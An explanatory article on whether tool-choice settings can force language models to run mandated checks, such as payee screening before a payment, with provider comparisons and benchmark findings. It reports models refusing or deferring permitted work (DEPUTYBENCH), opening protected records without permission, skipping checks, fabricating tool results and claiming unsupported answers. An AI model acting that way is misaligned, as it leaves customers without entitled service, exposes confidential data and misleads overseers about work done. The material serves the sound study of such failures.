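# Can structured tool calling force a language model to run required checks?

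## Tool calls, required checks and the steps between them

A language model takes in text and generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Generating text does not by itself look up an account or send money. Tool calling, also called function calling, connects the model to software that can do these things. A developer describes some functions to the model, which can then generate a tool call, structured output that names one of the functions and gives its arguments. The application is the developer's own program, which sends requests to the model, executes its tool calls and returns the results.

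A mandated check is a tool call that the developer requires before a given action or answer. For example, a bank that lets an AI assistant send payments will want to screen each payee first, so it could make the screening a tool and require the model to call it before any payment. The payment is then the guarded action, the one that may happen only after the check has passed. The developer could impose the requirement through a sentence in the model's instructions, a setting in the interface or a rule in the application's code.

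### The tool-calling loop

Suppose the bank's assistant has two tools, `screen_payee(payee, amount)` and `send_payment(payee, amount)`. The application sends a definition of each tool along with its request to the model. Anthropic's *Define tools*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, gives such a definition three main parts: a name, a plain-language description and a schema. A schema is a formal description of the fields and value types that a tool call may contain, usually in a notation called JSON Schema. For the screening tool the whole definition might look like this:

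```json
{
  "name": "screen_payee",
  "description": "Screens a payee for a payment of a given amount. Call this before send_payment.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["payee", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The schema lists two fields, gives each a type and marks both as required. A schema can also restrict a field to a fixed set of values, such as "celsius" and "fahrenheit" for a temperature unit. The instruction to screen before paying is in the description, which is ordinary prose.

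The model receives all of this as text. When a request includes tools, Anthropic's interface builds a system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) from the tool definitions and any instructions the developer has written. OpenAI also inserts the definitions into the system message, using a syntax it has trained its models on, and bills the developer for the tokens. The model does not receive the function's code. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to the company's software for running openly available models, shows how that software can generate the schema from a Python function, using its name, its argument names and types, and the explanatory comment at the top, but not the code underneath.

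The model then generates its response token by token, including any tool call. Commercial interfaces tend to hide this by giving the application an object with the function's name and arguments already separated. Hugging Face's guide shows the raw output. Given a question about the temperature in Paris, the example model generates a marker that opens a tool call, a line of text with the function's name and the arguments "Paris, France" and "celsius", and a marker that closes the call. Software then has to find that line and parse it.

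At this point nobody has measured the temperature. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* states, "The Model doesn't execute the function itself," and makes execution the application's responsibility. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the call as a structured request and says the model never runs anything on its own. If the application discards the request, the function doesn't run.

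If the application executes the function, it sends the model a second request containing the conversation so far, the model's tool call and the result, with an identifier that matches the result to the call. According to OpenAI, the result is typically a string, and the developer can choose its format, such as structured data, an error code or a plain sentence. The model generates its next response from this longer text. That response may be an answer for the user or may contain another call, in which case the application repeats the process. In Anthropic's version, the loop continues as long as each response has a label showing that the model stopped to use a tool. Any other label ends the loop, including those for a finished answer, a refusal or an exhausted token limit.

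In the example in Hugging Face's guide, the temperature function is a dummy whose only line of code returns the number 22. The application passes "22" back, and the model writes that the temperature in Paris right now is 22°C. The model can't distinguish this function from one that reads a thermometer, because it receives only the schema and the returned result, not the implementation.

Two things complicate required checks. First, a single response can contain several tool calls, and OpenAI advises developers to write their applications on the assumption that it will. Second, providers run some tools on their own servers. For web search and code execution, for instance, the model still only generates the request, and Anthropic's software executes it and returns the result to the model, usually before the application sees anything. A bank's payee screening depends on the bank's own records,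 so it would normally be a client-side tool, meaning one that the application executes.

Many current models also generate thinking, which is text that works through a problem before the visible answer or tool call. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping the approaches that fail. Developers who use these models receive a summary written by a different model, never the raw text. On many models, the field is empty unless they request the summary. Under the adaptive setting, now the usual one, the model may skip thinking when a request is simple.

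A model can think between tool calls as well as before the first. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* illustrates the difference with a question about sales revenue that takes two tools to answer. With thinking between calls, the model reasons about the calculator's result before it generates a database query. Without it, the model thinks only at the start and generates the query directly after the calculator's result. In the bank's case, a model without thinking between calls would generate the payment call directly after the screening result.

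### Screening a payee before a payment

Checks of this sort exist in ordinary banking. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation, payment providers in the euro area have had to offer payers a verification service since October 2025. According to the European Central Bank's page *Instant Payments Regulation*, the service compares the account identifier with the intended payee's name and returns "match", "close match", "no match" or "other" before the payer initiates the payment. The regulation separately requires providers of instant transfers to check at least daily whether any of their customers are under targeted financial restrictions. Banks are also deciding whether AI systems may start payments. *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said within one week that outside AI agents cannot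 move customer money.

The bank in the example is simpler than any of these and uses its own assistant. Its screening tool looks the payee up in the bank's records of sanctioned parties and reported frauds, compares the amount with a limit for that payee, and returns "clear", "review" or "blocked". Before the application executes any `send_payment(payee, amount)` call, the bank requires the assistant to have called `screen_payee(payee, amount)` with the same payee and amount and received "clear". The rule therefore covers which tool runs, on what arguments, with what result and in what order.

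A customer asks the assistant to pay an invoice for €18,400 from a supplier, Halden Marine. The trace, which is the ordered record of tool calls and results in one run, should come out like this:

```
1  call    screen_payee(payee="Halden Marine", amount=18400)
2  result  "clear"
3  call    send_payment(payee="Halden Marine", amount=18400)
4  result  "sent"
```

This run takes three requests to the model. The first contains the customer's message and the two tool definitions, and the model generates the screening call, perhaps after some thinking. The application runs the screening and includes the result, "clear", in the second request, and the model generates the payment call. The application executes the payment and sends the third request, and the model tells the customer that the money has gone. Lines 1 and 3 come from the model, and lines 2 and 4 come from the application. The payment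 itself took place in the bank's software, between lines 3 and 4.

### What has to hold for the check to work

A developer who requires the screening call wants more than a line in a trace. The check is effective if the bank's money moves only when the screening has really cleared that payee for that amount, and if the assistant has not waved through a case that anyone looking at it would have questioned. Getting from the requirement to that outcome takes an argument, which developers seldom write down:

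1. The interface can make the call appear.
2. The call's contents are true and concern the right case.
3. The model reasons about the case.
4. The application executes the call, and the model reports its genuine result.
5. The action follows the result.

Therefore, requiring the call makes the check effective.

Each of these premises can fail while all the ones before it hold, and the payee example is enough to show it.

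The model may never call the required check. For example, a customer asks for a payment, the model generates `send_payment` straight away, and the application executes it. The instruction to screen first was only text in the prompt, and the model did not follow it. Developers who want to require a call usually have this failure in mind, and providers offer a request parameter, the tool-choice setting, that can require one.

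Suppose the model does make the screening call, but for the wrong company. The invoice comes from Halden Marine Trading, which fraudsters registered last month, but the model screens Halden Marine, the supplier the bank has paid for years. The tool correctly returns "clear", and the assistant pays Halden Marine Trading. Counting screening calls wouldn't catch the error, because the trace contains one in the right place with a passing result. Strict mode, a setting under which the provider makes the arguments conform to the schema, wouldn't catch it either, because both names are strings.

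A call can also name the right payee but include false information. If the bank added a true-or-false field to the screening tool for whether the customer has confirmed the payee's account details, the model could enter "true" when the customer had confirmed nothing. The value has the right type, and the tool would accept it as true because it has no other source for that information.

The premise about reasoning doesn't apply equally to every check, because some checks hardly need reasoning. Looking a name up in a list works equally well whether or not the model thinks first. But the bank's list holds only what the bank already knows. Suppose the invoice really is from Halden Marine, but it gives a new account number and asks for payment within the hour. The model generates the correct screening call with no thinking, or with a few lines about the format of the amount. The result is "clear"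 because Halden Marine is in good standing, and the money goes to the new account. The check worked if the bank wanted only a lookup. But if the bank hoped that making the assistant stop and screen would also lead it to consider whether the payment looked right, the requirement produced only the call. For checks that consist mostly of judgement, such as a tool in which the model must record its own assessment of a payment's risk, the argument depends almost entirely on this premise.

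The check can still fail when the model's reasoning is sensible and its tool call is correct. If the screening service is down, the application may return an error message or an empty string, and the model may then tell the customer that Halden Marine has passed screening. This is a fabricated result, meaning one that the model reports although no tool returned it. The fault can also lie in the application. If a developer tested the assistant with a dummy screening function that always returns "clear" and forgot to replace it, the model will accurately report what it received even though no screening has taken place.

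The last gap is between the screening result and the payment. The application may screen the right payee and return "blocked", and the model may still generate `send_payment`, perhaps because the customer has insisted that the matter is urgent. The model may also generate both calls in a single response, before any screening result exists. An application that executes every call in a response will then run the screening, receive "blocked" and send the money anyway. The assistant could also screen €18,400 and pay €81,400. Nothing in the loop that the providers describe links the payment call to the screening call. "Blocked" is a string that the application adds to the conversation. It stops a payment only if the model's next output happens to be consistent with it, or if the developer has written a gate, which is program code that refuses the payment unless a recorded check satisfies the rule.

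## Forcing a call with the tool-choice setting

A developer can try to require the screening call with the tool-choice setting, a parameter usually named `tool_choice`. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI (the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models) all offer it, with slightly different modes and names.

| Mode | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic: the model may call tools or answer in text | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` | `auto` |
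| Any tool: the model must call at least one tool, and picks which | `required` | `any` | `ANY` | `required` |
| Named tool: the model must call the tool the developer names | a function object | `tool` with a name | `ANY` with one permitted name | a function object |
| None: the model may not call tools | `none` | `none` | `NONE` | `none` |
| Restricted subset: the model may call only the tools on a list | `allowed_tools` | no such mode | `allowed_function_names` | no such mode |

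The any-tool and named-tool modes produce forced calls, meaning calls that the setting requires the model to make. Automatic choice is the usual default. Google also has a `VALIDATED` mode, which lets the model choose between text and a call but makes any call follow the schema. It is the default when a request also uses Google's built-in tools.

Modes in the same row aren't quite equivalent. OpenAI describes its named mode as a call to exactly one function. Anthropic's named mode guarantees a call to the named tool but allows other calls beside it, which matters a lot for payments. At Google, the developer combines `ANY` with a list of permitted names, and the model can call only functions on that list.

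For a required check, the restricted subset may be the most useful option in the table. If the bank permits only `screen_payee` until it has a screening result, the model can't call `send_payment` before then. A developer could also leave the payment tool out of the request and add it later, but OpenAI offers `allowed_tools` partly so that the list of tools can stay the same. When the start of a request is unchanged, the provider can reuse stored work (the prompt cache) and charge less. The reason to keep the list fixed is stronger on Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, an application that changes the tools partway through a conversation and then sends back the model's earlier thinking gets an error by default. Anthropic has a separate mechanism for changing tools mid-conversation.

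### How a provider forces a call

When tool choice is automatic, the model can start its reply with text, a tool call or thinking. To force a call, Anthropic's interface writes the start of the reply (a prefill), and the model continues from there. If the prefill includes the marker that opens a tool call, the model then writes the rest of the call. When the setting names a specific tool, the prefill presumably includes the tool's name too, so the model writes only the arguments.

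This makes the guarantee strong, because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. It also means the model can't write an explanation before the call, even if the prompt explicitly asks for one, because the reply is already past the point where the explanation would go. Thinking normally comes before the reply too, and forcing a call skips it on every Claude model that accepts forced calls. Google describes `ANY` as a constraint on what the model can predict, which sounds more like constrained decoding (blocking the tokens that would break a required format) than prefilling.

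Albert (2024), in *Tool choice*, an Anthropic notebook since rerun on Claude Haiku 5.5, shows the same request with and without forcing. The model has two tools, a calculator and `print_sentiment_scores`, which takes positive, negative and neutral scores for a piece of text. The input is a tweet from someone who has just cooked an incredible meal. On automatic choice, the model generated 159 tokens of thinking, which included the points that nobody had requested sentiment analysis and that the tool was odd because it takes scores as input rather than text. It called neither tool and replied with a question about what the person had cooked. When the setting named `print_sentiment_scores`, the model called it with scores of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03, without generating any thinking tokens.

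The developer in that example wanted the scores, so forcing worked, but it also removed the step in which the model had noticed something strange about the call. In the bank's case, a model might notice in that step that the invoice comes from Halden Marine Trading and not Halden Marine. When the screening call is forced, the model fills in the payee without that step. Two runs on one tweet show that forcing removes the step, but not how often this would change the payee's name.

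### Which models accept forced calls

Several of the most capable models no longer accept settings that force a tool call. As of November 2026, Anthropic lists six Claude models that reject both the any-tool and the named-tool mode, whatever their thinking settings. The table also includes three models that accept these modes, and it shows each model's thinking behaviour.

| Claude model | Forced calls | Thinking |
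|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | rejected | always on |
| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | rejected | always on |
| Opus 5.5 | rejected | always on |
| Sonnet 5.5 | rejected | adaptive |
| Fable 5 | accepted | always on |
| Opus 5 | accepted | on by default |
| Haiku 5.5 | accepted | on by default |

A rejected request returns a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request, and the model generates nothing. Forced calls also fail under manual extended thinking, an older setting in which the developer sets a fixed budget of thinking tokens. Developers can't get round the restriction on the Fable and Mythos models by writing the opening of the reply themselves, known as a prefill, because versions 5.1 and 5.2 reject prefills too.

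The change arrived with Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic explains the change in *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*. Thinking is always on for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and a forced call would skip it. The model would then write its reasoning into the tool's arguments, which makes the arguments worse. In the screening tool, for example, the payee field is a string, so it would accept "Halden Marine (the invoice has Halden Marine Trading, probably the same firm)", and the bank's lookup would then search for a company of that name.

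That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the table. Thinking was also always on in Fable 5, which accepts forced calls, so always-on thinking doesn't make forcing impossible. Sonnet 5.5 rejects forced calls, although Anthropic lists its thinking as adaptive and doesn't call it "always on", as it does for the Opus and Fable models. The restriction looks more like a judgement about quality that Anthropic made in September and has applied to most models since.

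Anthropic's general guide to defining tools still says that, in testing, forcing a call without any text before it "should not reduce performance". This and the newer statement could both be true if the guide is about losing an introductory sentence on models that still accept forcing, and the newer statement is about losing thinking on models that rely on it. Anthropic gives no figures for either, so a developer using Opus 5 or Haiku 5.5 would have to compare the arguments of forced and unforced calls.

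Kimi has a similar but narrower conflict. According to the July 2026 documentation for Kimi K3, forcing a named tool while thinking is on returns a 400 error. The documentation puts no such restriction on `required`, which it recommends for workflows with a mandatory database lookup. A developer who wants Kimi to think and call a particular tool could therefore send `required` with only that tool in the request.

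GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol make tool calls only through OpenAI's Responses API, not the older Chat Completions API. OpenAI's guide describes the `required` and named modes without exempting either model, which suggests that both accept forced calls, though OpenAI doesn't confirm this for each model. Google's guide, as of June 2026, demonstrates `ANY` on Gemini 3.5 Flash and predates Gemini 4. Since two adjacent versions of Fable handled forced calls differently, it is sensible to test a forced request on Gemini 4.

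Software that sits between the application and the provider can hide these differences until a request fails. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers in a common format, translates OpenAI's `required` into Anthropic's `any`. It warns that a request that worked on Fable 5 will fail unchanged on Fable 5.1 because, as Anthropic also explains, a forced call would skip thinking. For a required check, an error is a fairly safe way to fail, because no payment can follow without a response. It is more dangerous if the application handles the error by retrying with automatic tool choice, because payments then resume with the check now optional, even though nobody decided to make it so.

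### One request at a time

When a provider does accept a forced call, the guarantee covers only one response. According to Kimi, the setting applies separately to each request and constrains only the response to that request. Suppose the application forces the screening call for Halden Marine and then returns to automatic choice. If the customer adds, "And send the same to Orrin Freight," the earlier setting doesn't affect the new request, and the model can generate the second payment without a screening call.

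The application can't reliably force screening only when a payment is coming, because it has to choose the mode before the model generates anything, and whether a payment is coming usually depends on what the model generates. The bank could force screening after every customer message. Then a customer who asks about opening hours also triggers a screening call, and the model has to fill in the required `payee` and `amount` fields even though there is no payment. Or the bank could classify messages first and force the call only for those that look like payment requests, but then the check is only as reliable as the classifier.

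The any-tool mode handles irrelevant messages better than a forced `screen_payee` call does, if the developer provides a harmless tool the model can call instead. Albert's text-message assistant has one tool for looking up a customer and another for texting the customer, and the setting requires it to use one of them. When someone asks about an order without giving a username, the model uses the texting tool to ask for one. When someone sends gibberish, the model texts back that it didn't understand.

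For the bank's two tools, though, the any-tool mode is close to useless as a safeguard. The model must call a tool, but `send_payment` counts as one, so a response that pays the supplier without screening meets the requirement.

An application also can't leave a forced mode on for the whole run. If every request requires a call, the model can never produce the final message to the customer, and the loop continues until the application stops it. With `screen_payee` as the named tool, the model would screen the same payee repeatedly.

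Developers have asked for something between the any-tool and named-tool modes. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wanted to guarantee a call to a planning tool without blocking other calls in the same response. A respondent agreed that OpenAI's interface has no mode for "must include this tool, may add others", and endorsed requiring some call, checking whether the right one is in the response, and forcing it in a second request if it isn't. This workaround does little harm when the other tools only read data. If one of them sends money, the application must also hold every call from the first response until the required check has run, because otherwise the payment may go out before the second request does.

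### Screening and payment in the same response

On the Claude models that accept forcing, the named-tool mode already behaves much like the one the forum user wanted. Albert also tried a tweet whose author had four cats, adopted two more and asked readers to guess the total. On automatic choice, Haiku 5.5 generated brief reasoning and called only the calculator. With `print_sentiment_scores` forced, it called that tool and then, in the same response, called the calculator with 4 and 2.

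A stray addition is harmless. Put the bank's tools in their place, with `screen_payee` forced, and the trace could look like this:

```
   response to request 1
1  call    screen_payee(payee="Halden Marine", amount=18400)
2  call    send_payment(payee="Halden Marine", amount=18400)
   end of response; the application starts executing
3  result  "blocked"
4  result  "sent"
```

The interface has done everything the setting requires. The named call is present, comes first, and has the right arguments. But the model generated line 2 before line 3 existed, and executing the calls in order doesn't help. Even if the application waited for the screening to finish before starting the payment, it would still send the money, because the payment was already in the batch and the application had no instruction to drop it.

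Google contrasts parallel calls, which are for functions that don't depend on one another, with sequential calls. In its example of sequential calls, a user wants the thermostat set according to the temperature in London, so the model reads the temperature first and sets the thermostat in a later response. The bank needs this order. But the model has to infer that one call depends on the other, because a tool definition can record the dependency only in its prose description.

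Providers let developers turn parallel calls off. In Anthropic's interface, adding `disable_parallel_tool_use` to the tool-choice setting makes a forced request produce exactly one call. OpenAI's equivalent is to set `parallel_tool_calls` to false, which limits a response to zero or one call, so combining it with `required` should produce one. At Google, a permitted list that contains only `screen_payee` keeps the payment out of the response. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* notes that `disable_parallel_tool_use` has to be on the request that produces the calls. Adding it to the next request has no effect on a payment the model has already requested.

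### Calls from programs the model writes

Some models can also call tools from inside a program. Under programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short piece of code, the provider runs it in an isolated environment, and the code calls the developer's tools as ordinary functions. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. One script can run all 20 lookups and return only the employees who overspent, instead of passing thousands of expense items through the model. For the bank, the program might be:

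```python
status = await screen_payee({"payee": "Halden Marine", "amount": 18400})
if status == "clear":
    await send_payment({"payee": "Halden Marine", "amount": 18400})
```

This improves on the parallel batch by making the payment wait for the result. An interpreter evaluates the condition and skips the second call if the result is "blocked". But the model wrote the condition, so it could just as easily have left out the screening or written `if status != "blocked"`, which would also pay everyone whose result is "review".

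The tool-choice setting can't prevent this. Anthropic says developers cannot use it to force a programmatic call to a specific tool. If a tool is available only to programs, naming it in the setting returns an error. Programmatic calls also don't support strict mode or `disable_parallel_tool_use`.

The model also has less opportunity to consider the screening result. Intermediate results go to the running program rather than into the model's context, so the model sees what the screening returned only if the program outputs it, and by then the program has sent the payment. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, which describes a version that runs JavaScript, recommends direct calls whenever each result needs fresh judgement from the model and, by default, for actions that write data or need approval.

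The bank can follow that advice by setting the `allowed_callers` field in each tool's definition, which specifies whether the model may call the tool directly, from a program, or both. Both providers allow only direct calls by default. OpenAI describes the field as a restriction, while Anthropic says only that Claude "is guided" to call the tool in the permitted way.

At both providers, when a program calls one of the developer's own tools, it pauses while the application executes the call and returns the result. Each call carries a label that shows whether it came from a program. The application can therefore refuse a payment requested by a program just as it can refuse one the model requests directly. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, even when a hosted program makes it.

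### Forcing the screening, then restoring automatic choice

Put together, these limits lead to a pattern in which the setting changes from one request to the next. Kimi recommends a version of it for searches, with `required` on the first turn and `auto` once the search is done. For the Halden Marine payment, on a model that accepts forced calls, the run would be:

| Request | Tool-choice setting | The model generates | The application then |
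|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | named tool: `screen_payee`, parallel calls off | the screening call | runs the screening and receives "clear" |
| 2 | automatic, parallel calls off | the payment call | sends the payment |
| 3 | automatic | a message to the customer | ends the loop |

The first request guarantees the screening call and keeps the payment out of the same response. The second request includes the screening result, so the model at least has "clear" or "blocked" in its context when it generates its next call. Opus 5 skips thinking for the forced call, so returning to automatic choice also lets it think about the result before it pays.

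The pattern can't make the second request depend on the result of the first. If the screening returns "blocked", automatic choice still lets the model call `send_payment`. To prevent this, the application can send request 2 with `none`, the mode that forbids all calls, so the model can only write to the customer. This works even on the Claude models that reject forcing, since they all accept `none`. Like every other mode, `none` lasts for one request, so if the customer writes back to insist, the application has to have stored the result and must forbid the payment again.

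According to Kimi, changing the tool-choice setting leaves the prompt cache intact, so developers can adjust it freely from request to request. Anthropic lists the setting among the likely causes when every request misses the cache, so switching modes could be noticeably more expensive on Claude in a long conversation with a long system prompt.

Request 1 has to change for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and the other models that reject forced calls. Anthropic advises developers to keep automatic choice, name the tool in the instructions and use strict mode for the arguments. When the application, not the user, requires the call, it suggests adding a system message after the user's latest message. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* includes a sample message that names the tool, states that the application requires the call in this turn, tells the model to begin its response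 with the call, and ends, "Do not reply with text only." The system message normally stays in the history. A newer option, in beta when Fable 5.1 came out, applies the message to one turn, then removes it from the model's input.

All of this is text that the model reads, like the sentence in the tool's description. Its one advantage over forcing is that the model can think before it makes the call. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 reliably follows explicit instructions about tools, but doesn't say how often it fails to. The application can look for the screening call in the response and ask again if it's missing. But the last step of the forum's workaround, forcing the call, isn't available on these models. If the model still hasn't made the call after a second or third request, the application's only safe option is to refuse the payment.

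## What happens when a check is requested but not forced

If a model doesn't accept forced calls, or the application has gone back to automatic choice, the application relies on a text instruction to get the model to screen the payee. Models usually follow such instructions. In 2026, several research groups measured how often models don't, and found rates from zero to more than a quarter. The groups tested very different models and tasks, and counted different things.

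### What counts as skipping

A model skips a check when an instruction requires the check, the tool is available, and the model acts or answers without calling it. Two other errors can look much the same in a trace:

```
skipped      send_payment("Halden Marine Trading", 18400)

late         send_payment("Halden Marine Trading", 18400)
             screen_payee("Halden Marine Trading", 18400)

wrong payee  screen_payee("Halden Marine", 18400)
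             send_payment("Halden Marine Trading", 18400)
```

A late screening may help the bank recover the money, but it can't stop the payment. Screening the wrong payee is an error in the call's arguments and needs a different remedy. A more direct instruction might get the model to make a call it would have skipped, but it wouldn't stop the model from copying the wrong name.

Sometimes a model leaves out a check for a defensible reason. Suppose the customer pays Halden Marine's invoice in two halves, and the bank has told the assistant only to "screen each payee before paying". A model that screens once and pays twice has arguably obeyed, although the bank wanted a screening for each payment. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes three conditions for identifying these cases: the model relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or silent on the point, and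 a competent person could defensibly have made the same decision. The way to prevent them is to write the rule more clearly. A benchmark that counts them as disobedience will overstate how often models skip required checks.

Skipped checks are also easy to miss because the outcome is often right anyway. A bank that confirms only that the right supplier received the right amount would not notice a missing screening. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models through 120 simulated customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right outcome, but 466 of those (80%) broke a rule about the process. The 80% isn't a rate of skipped tool calls, because in 329 of the 466 runs the only violations were found by a language model that graded what the assistant told the customer, for instance whether it had given a legally required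 notice. The other 137 broke at least one fixed rule, such as a rule about the order of events.

### Skipping rates with automatic tool choice

In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 1,000 single questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, with tool choice set to automatic. For 750 of the questions, the answer had to come from a tool. In the finance prompt, for example, Soni told the model to call the relevant tool for any specific value and added, "Do not answer from memory." The rate at which models skipped the tool on these 750 questions ranged from 11.8% (Grok 4.3) to 28.5% (Qwen2.5-7B), with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 15.6%. These rates somewhat overstate skipping as defined above, because Soni also counts refusals and tool calls that the model only writes out as text in its answer.

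The remaining 250 questions, such as how dollar-cost averaging works, needed no tool. Seventeen of the models almost never called one on these questions. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78% of them yet still skipped it on 24% of the questions that needed it, so calling tools readily evidently doesn't ensure that a model calls them when needed.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) studied procedures with many steps. Its software takes a written manual and a list of tools, and uses a language model to generate tasks together with checks on the trace. The language model also writes a separate formal description of the manual's rules, and a logic solver searches for runs on which the checks and the description conflict. The team repaired or discarded tasks with conflicts, then inspected the rest by hand. That left 285 tasks in six domains: procurement, aircraft cabin safety, airline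 bookings, retail, telecoms and the doctor's job in a video game. Six small or inexpensive models attempted every task five times. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and four open models with between 8 and 36 billion parameters.

Some of the checks require a call, some forbid one, and some set an order between two calls. An ordering check has an anchor, the call that fixes where the other call may go. In "`send_payment` must come after `screen_payee`", the anchor is `screen_payee`. If the model pays without screening, the payment has nothing to come after, and the grading program records a missing anchor rather than a wrong order. Across all the runs, the models failed 10,895 checks:

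| Why the check failed | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The trace lacked a required call | 6,349 | 58% |
| The trace lacked an anchor call | 2,006 | 18% |
| The model made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The calls came in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| No permitted alternative was present | 105 | 1% |

Missing calls account for 76% of the failures, and calls in the wrong order account for only 2%. When these models called both tools, they mostly called them in the right order. They most often skipped lookups, such as retail item details (615 failures) and warehouse stock (449).

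The 76% is a share of failed checks, though, not of failed runs. If the bank's assistant paid without screening, it could fail three checks for that one omission: one that requires the screening, one that uses it as an anchor and one that forbids an unscreened payment. A required call also counts as missing if its arguments don't match, so screening Halden Marine instead of Halden Marine Trading would count in the first row of the table. A response with no tool calls fails every check that requires one. Haiku 4.5 made no tool calls in 21% of its failures on cabin safety.

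In one retail task, a customer wants to swap an item in an order for another. On all five attempts, Qwen3.6, the largest of the open models, made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer be changed, and did not modify it. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 8B looked up the order, skipped the item lookups and went straight to modifying it, also on all five attempts.

### One missing field and one permitted lookup

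The manuals in *MANTRA* are up to 16,644 words long, so a model might skip a lookup because it has lost track of a rule. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) rules out this explanation. Each prompt contains a small table of five candidates and a rule for who qualifies. The model must name the one candidate who qualifies or answer that the table doesn't establish one. One field that could change the answer is marked `NOT_SUPPLIED`, which the prompt defines as unknown, not false. The prompt also forbids assumptions, gives the exact location of the missing field and permits one call to look it up.

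In one example, a candidate needs three YES values to qualify. Lucas has all three, while Emma has two and her third is missing. If the missing value is YES, both qualify and there is no single answer. Qwen3-32B recognized this in its thinking, but then reasoned that Emma shouldn't count because nobody could confirm her value. It never called the requested check and answered "Lucas" with the status "established".

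Bronder calls it an unsupported claim when a model answers "established" without doing a necessary lookup, even if the answer turns out to be right. A program can detect such a claim without access to the hidden value. It tries every legal value in the missing field, and if the correct answer changes, the lookup was necessary.

Qwen received each of 256 prompts twice, with different random seeds. In its 512 first responses, it made the call 469 times, ran out of tokens 4 times and answered without calling 39 times. Of those 39 answers, 33 were unsupported claims, or 6.4% of all 512 responses. A Gemma 4 31B setup made the call in all 512 responses.

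Bronder then returned to the point where each of the 33 claims had occurred and continued the conversation with a tool response. Each response had three versions, which differed only in a one-character code. Qwen withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when the code disproved it and kept it in all 33 when the code supported it. When the code meant that the lookup had returned no value, Qwen never withdrew the answer, even though it was no better supported than before. Bronder varied the codes' meanings between prompts, so Qwen couldn't have succeeded by withdrawing whenever it saw a particular letter.

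The information made the difference, since the extra turn and the familiar format had no effect by themselves. If the bank's application notices a missing screening, it should therefore run the screening and send the model the actual result, because a placeholder might not change the model's behavior.

An earlier experiment in the same study put such a correction to work automatically. A program waited for the model's final answer, applied the test for unsupported claims and, if the answer failed, fetched the missing value and let the model answer again. Qwen faced 64 cases that needed the lookup:

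| First response | Cases | After the automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the value | 41 | no intervention |
| Declined to name a candidate | 2 | no intervention |
| Unsupported claim, wrong | 10 | all 10 corrected |
| Unsupported claim, right by luck | 11 | all 11 kept, now with evidence |

Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, with 21 extra lookups. The program intervened on lucky answers as well as wrong ones because it couldn't tell them apart. A bank would want the same, since it can't know whether an unscreened payee is honest until it checks. In another 32 cases the table was already complete, and all the answers stayed correct. But Bronder deliberately sent redundant evidence in 30 of those, so they don't show how often the rule would trigger needlessly in ordinary use.

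One independent researcher ran this study on artificial tables, with two models on a local workstation. The two setups used different prompt formats, and Gemma ran with settings matched to Qwen's instead of the ones Google recommends, so 33 against 0 is not a fair comparison of the models. The 6.4% figure is also not a good estimate for any real assistant. But the study does establish that a model can skip a requested check even with one missing field, one permitted call and explicit instructions, so skipping doesn't require a long manual or a vague rule.

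### Current frontier models

Qwen3-32B is far behind the best models of late 2026. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested several of those models on whether they confirm that a request is authorised before acting on it. Each of the 100 tasks puts the same request into two versions of a simulated company, one whose rules permit it and one whose rules don't. The model has to find out which version it is in by using ordinary business tools. It passes the task if it completes the work when the request is permitted and does no harm when it isn't.

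| Model | Passed both versions | Only opened a protected record without permission | Took some other prohibited action | Refused or deferred permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The difference between the two middle columns matters most for payments. In one of Zhao and Lin's examples, an assistant has to pay an invoice to a newly named recipient, but company policy forbids anyone from opening the recipient's confidential bank details until verification has succeeded. In a typical failure, the model fetches the policy and the bank details at the same time, learns that verification has failed and refuses to pay. No payment is made, but the model has already read the confidential details. In the versions where the request wasn't allowed, Gemini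 4 Neon opened protected records too early about a third of the time but never went on to make a prohibited payment, export or disclosure. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely opened records too early, but it refused nearly a third of legitimate requests, often without reaching the record that would have shown whether to approve them.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often a model would go wrong in ordinary use, because Zhao and Lin used trial runs to select and harden the tasks. The numbers also don't directly measure how often models skip the verification, because skipping it does no harm in the version where the recipient is genuine, and the benchmark doesn't count it as a violation there.

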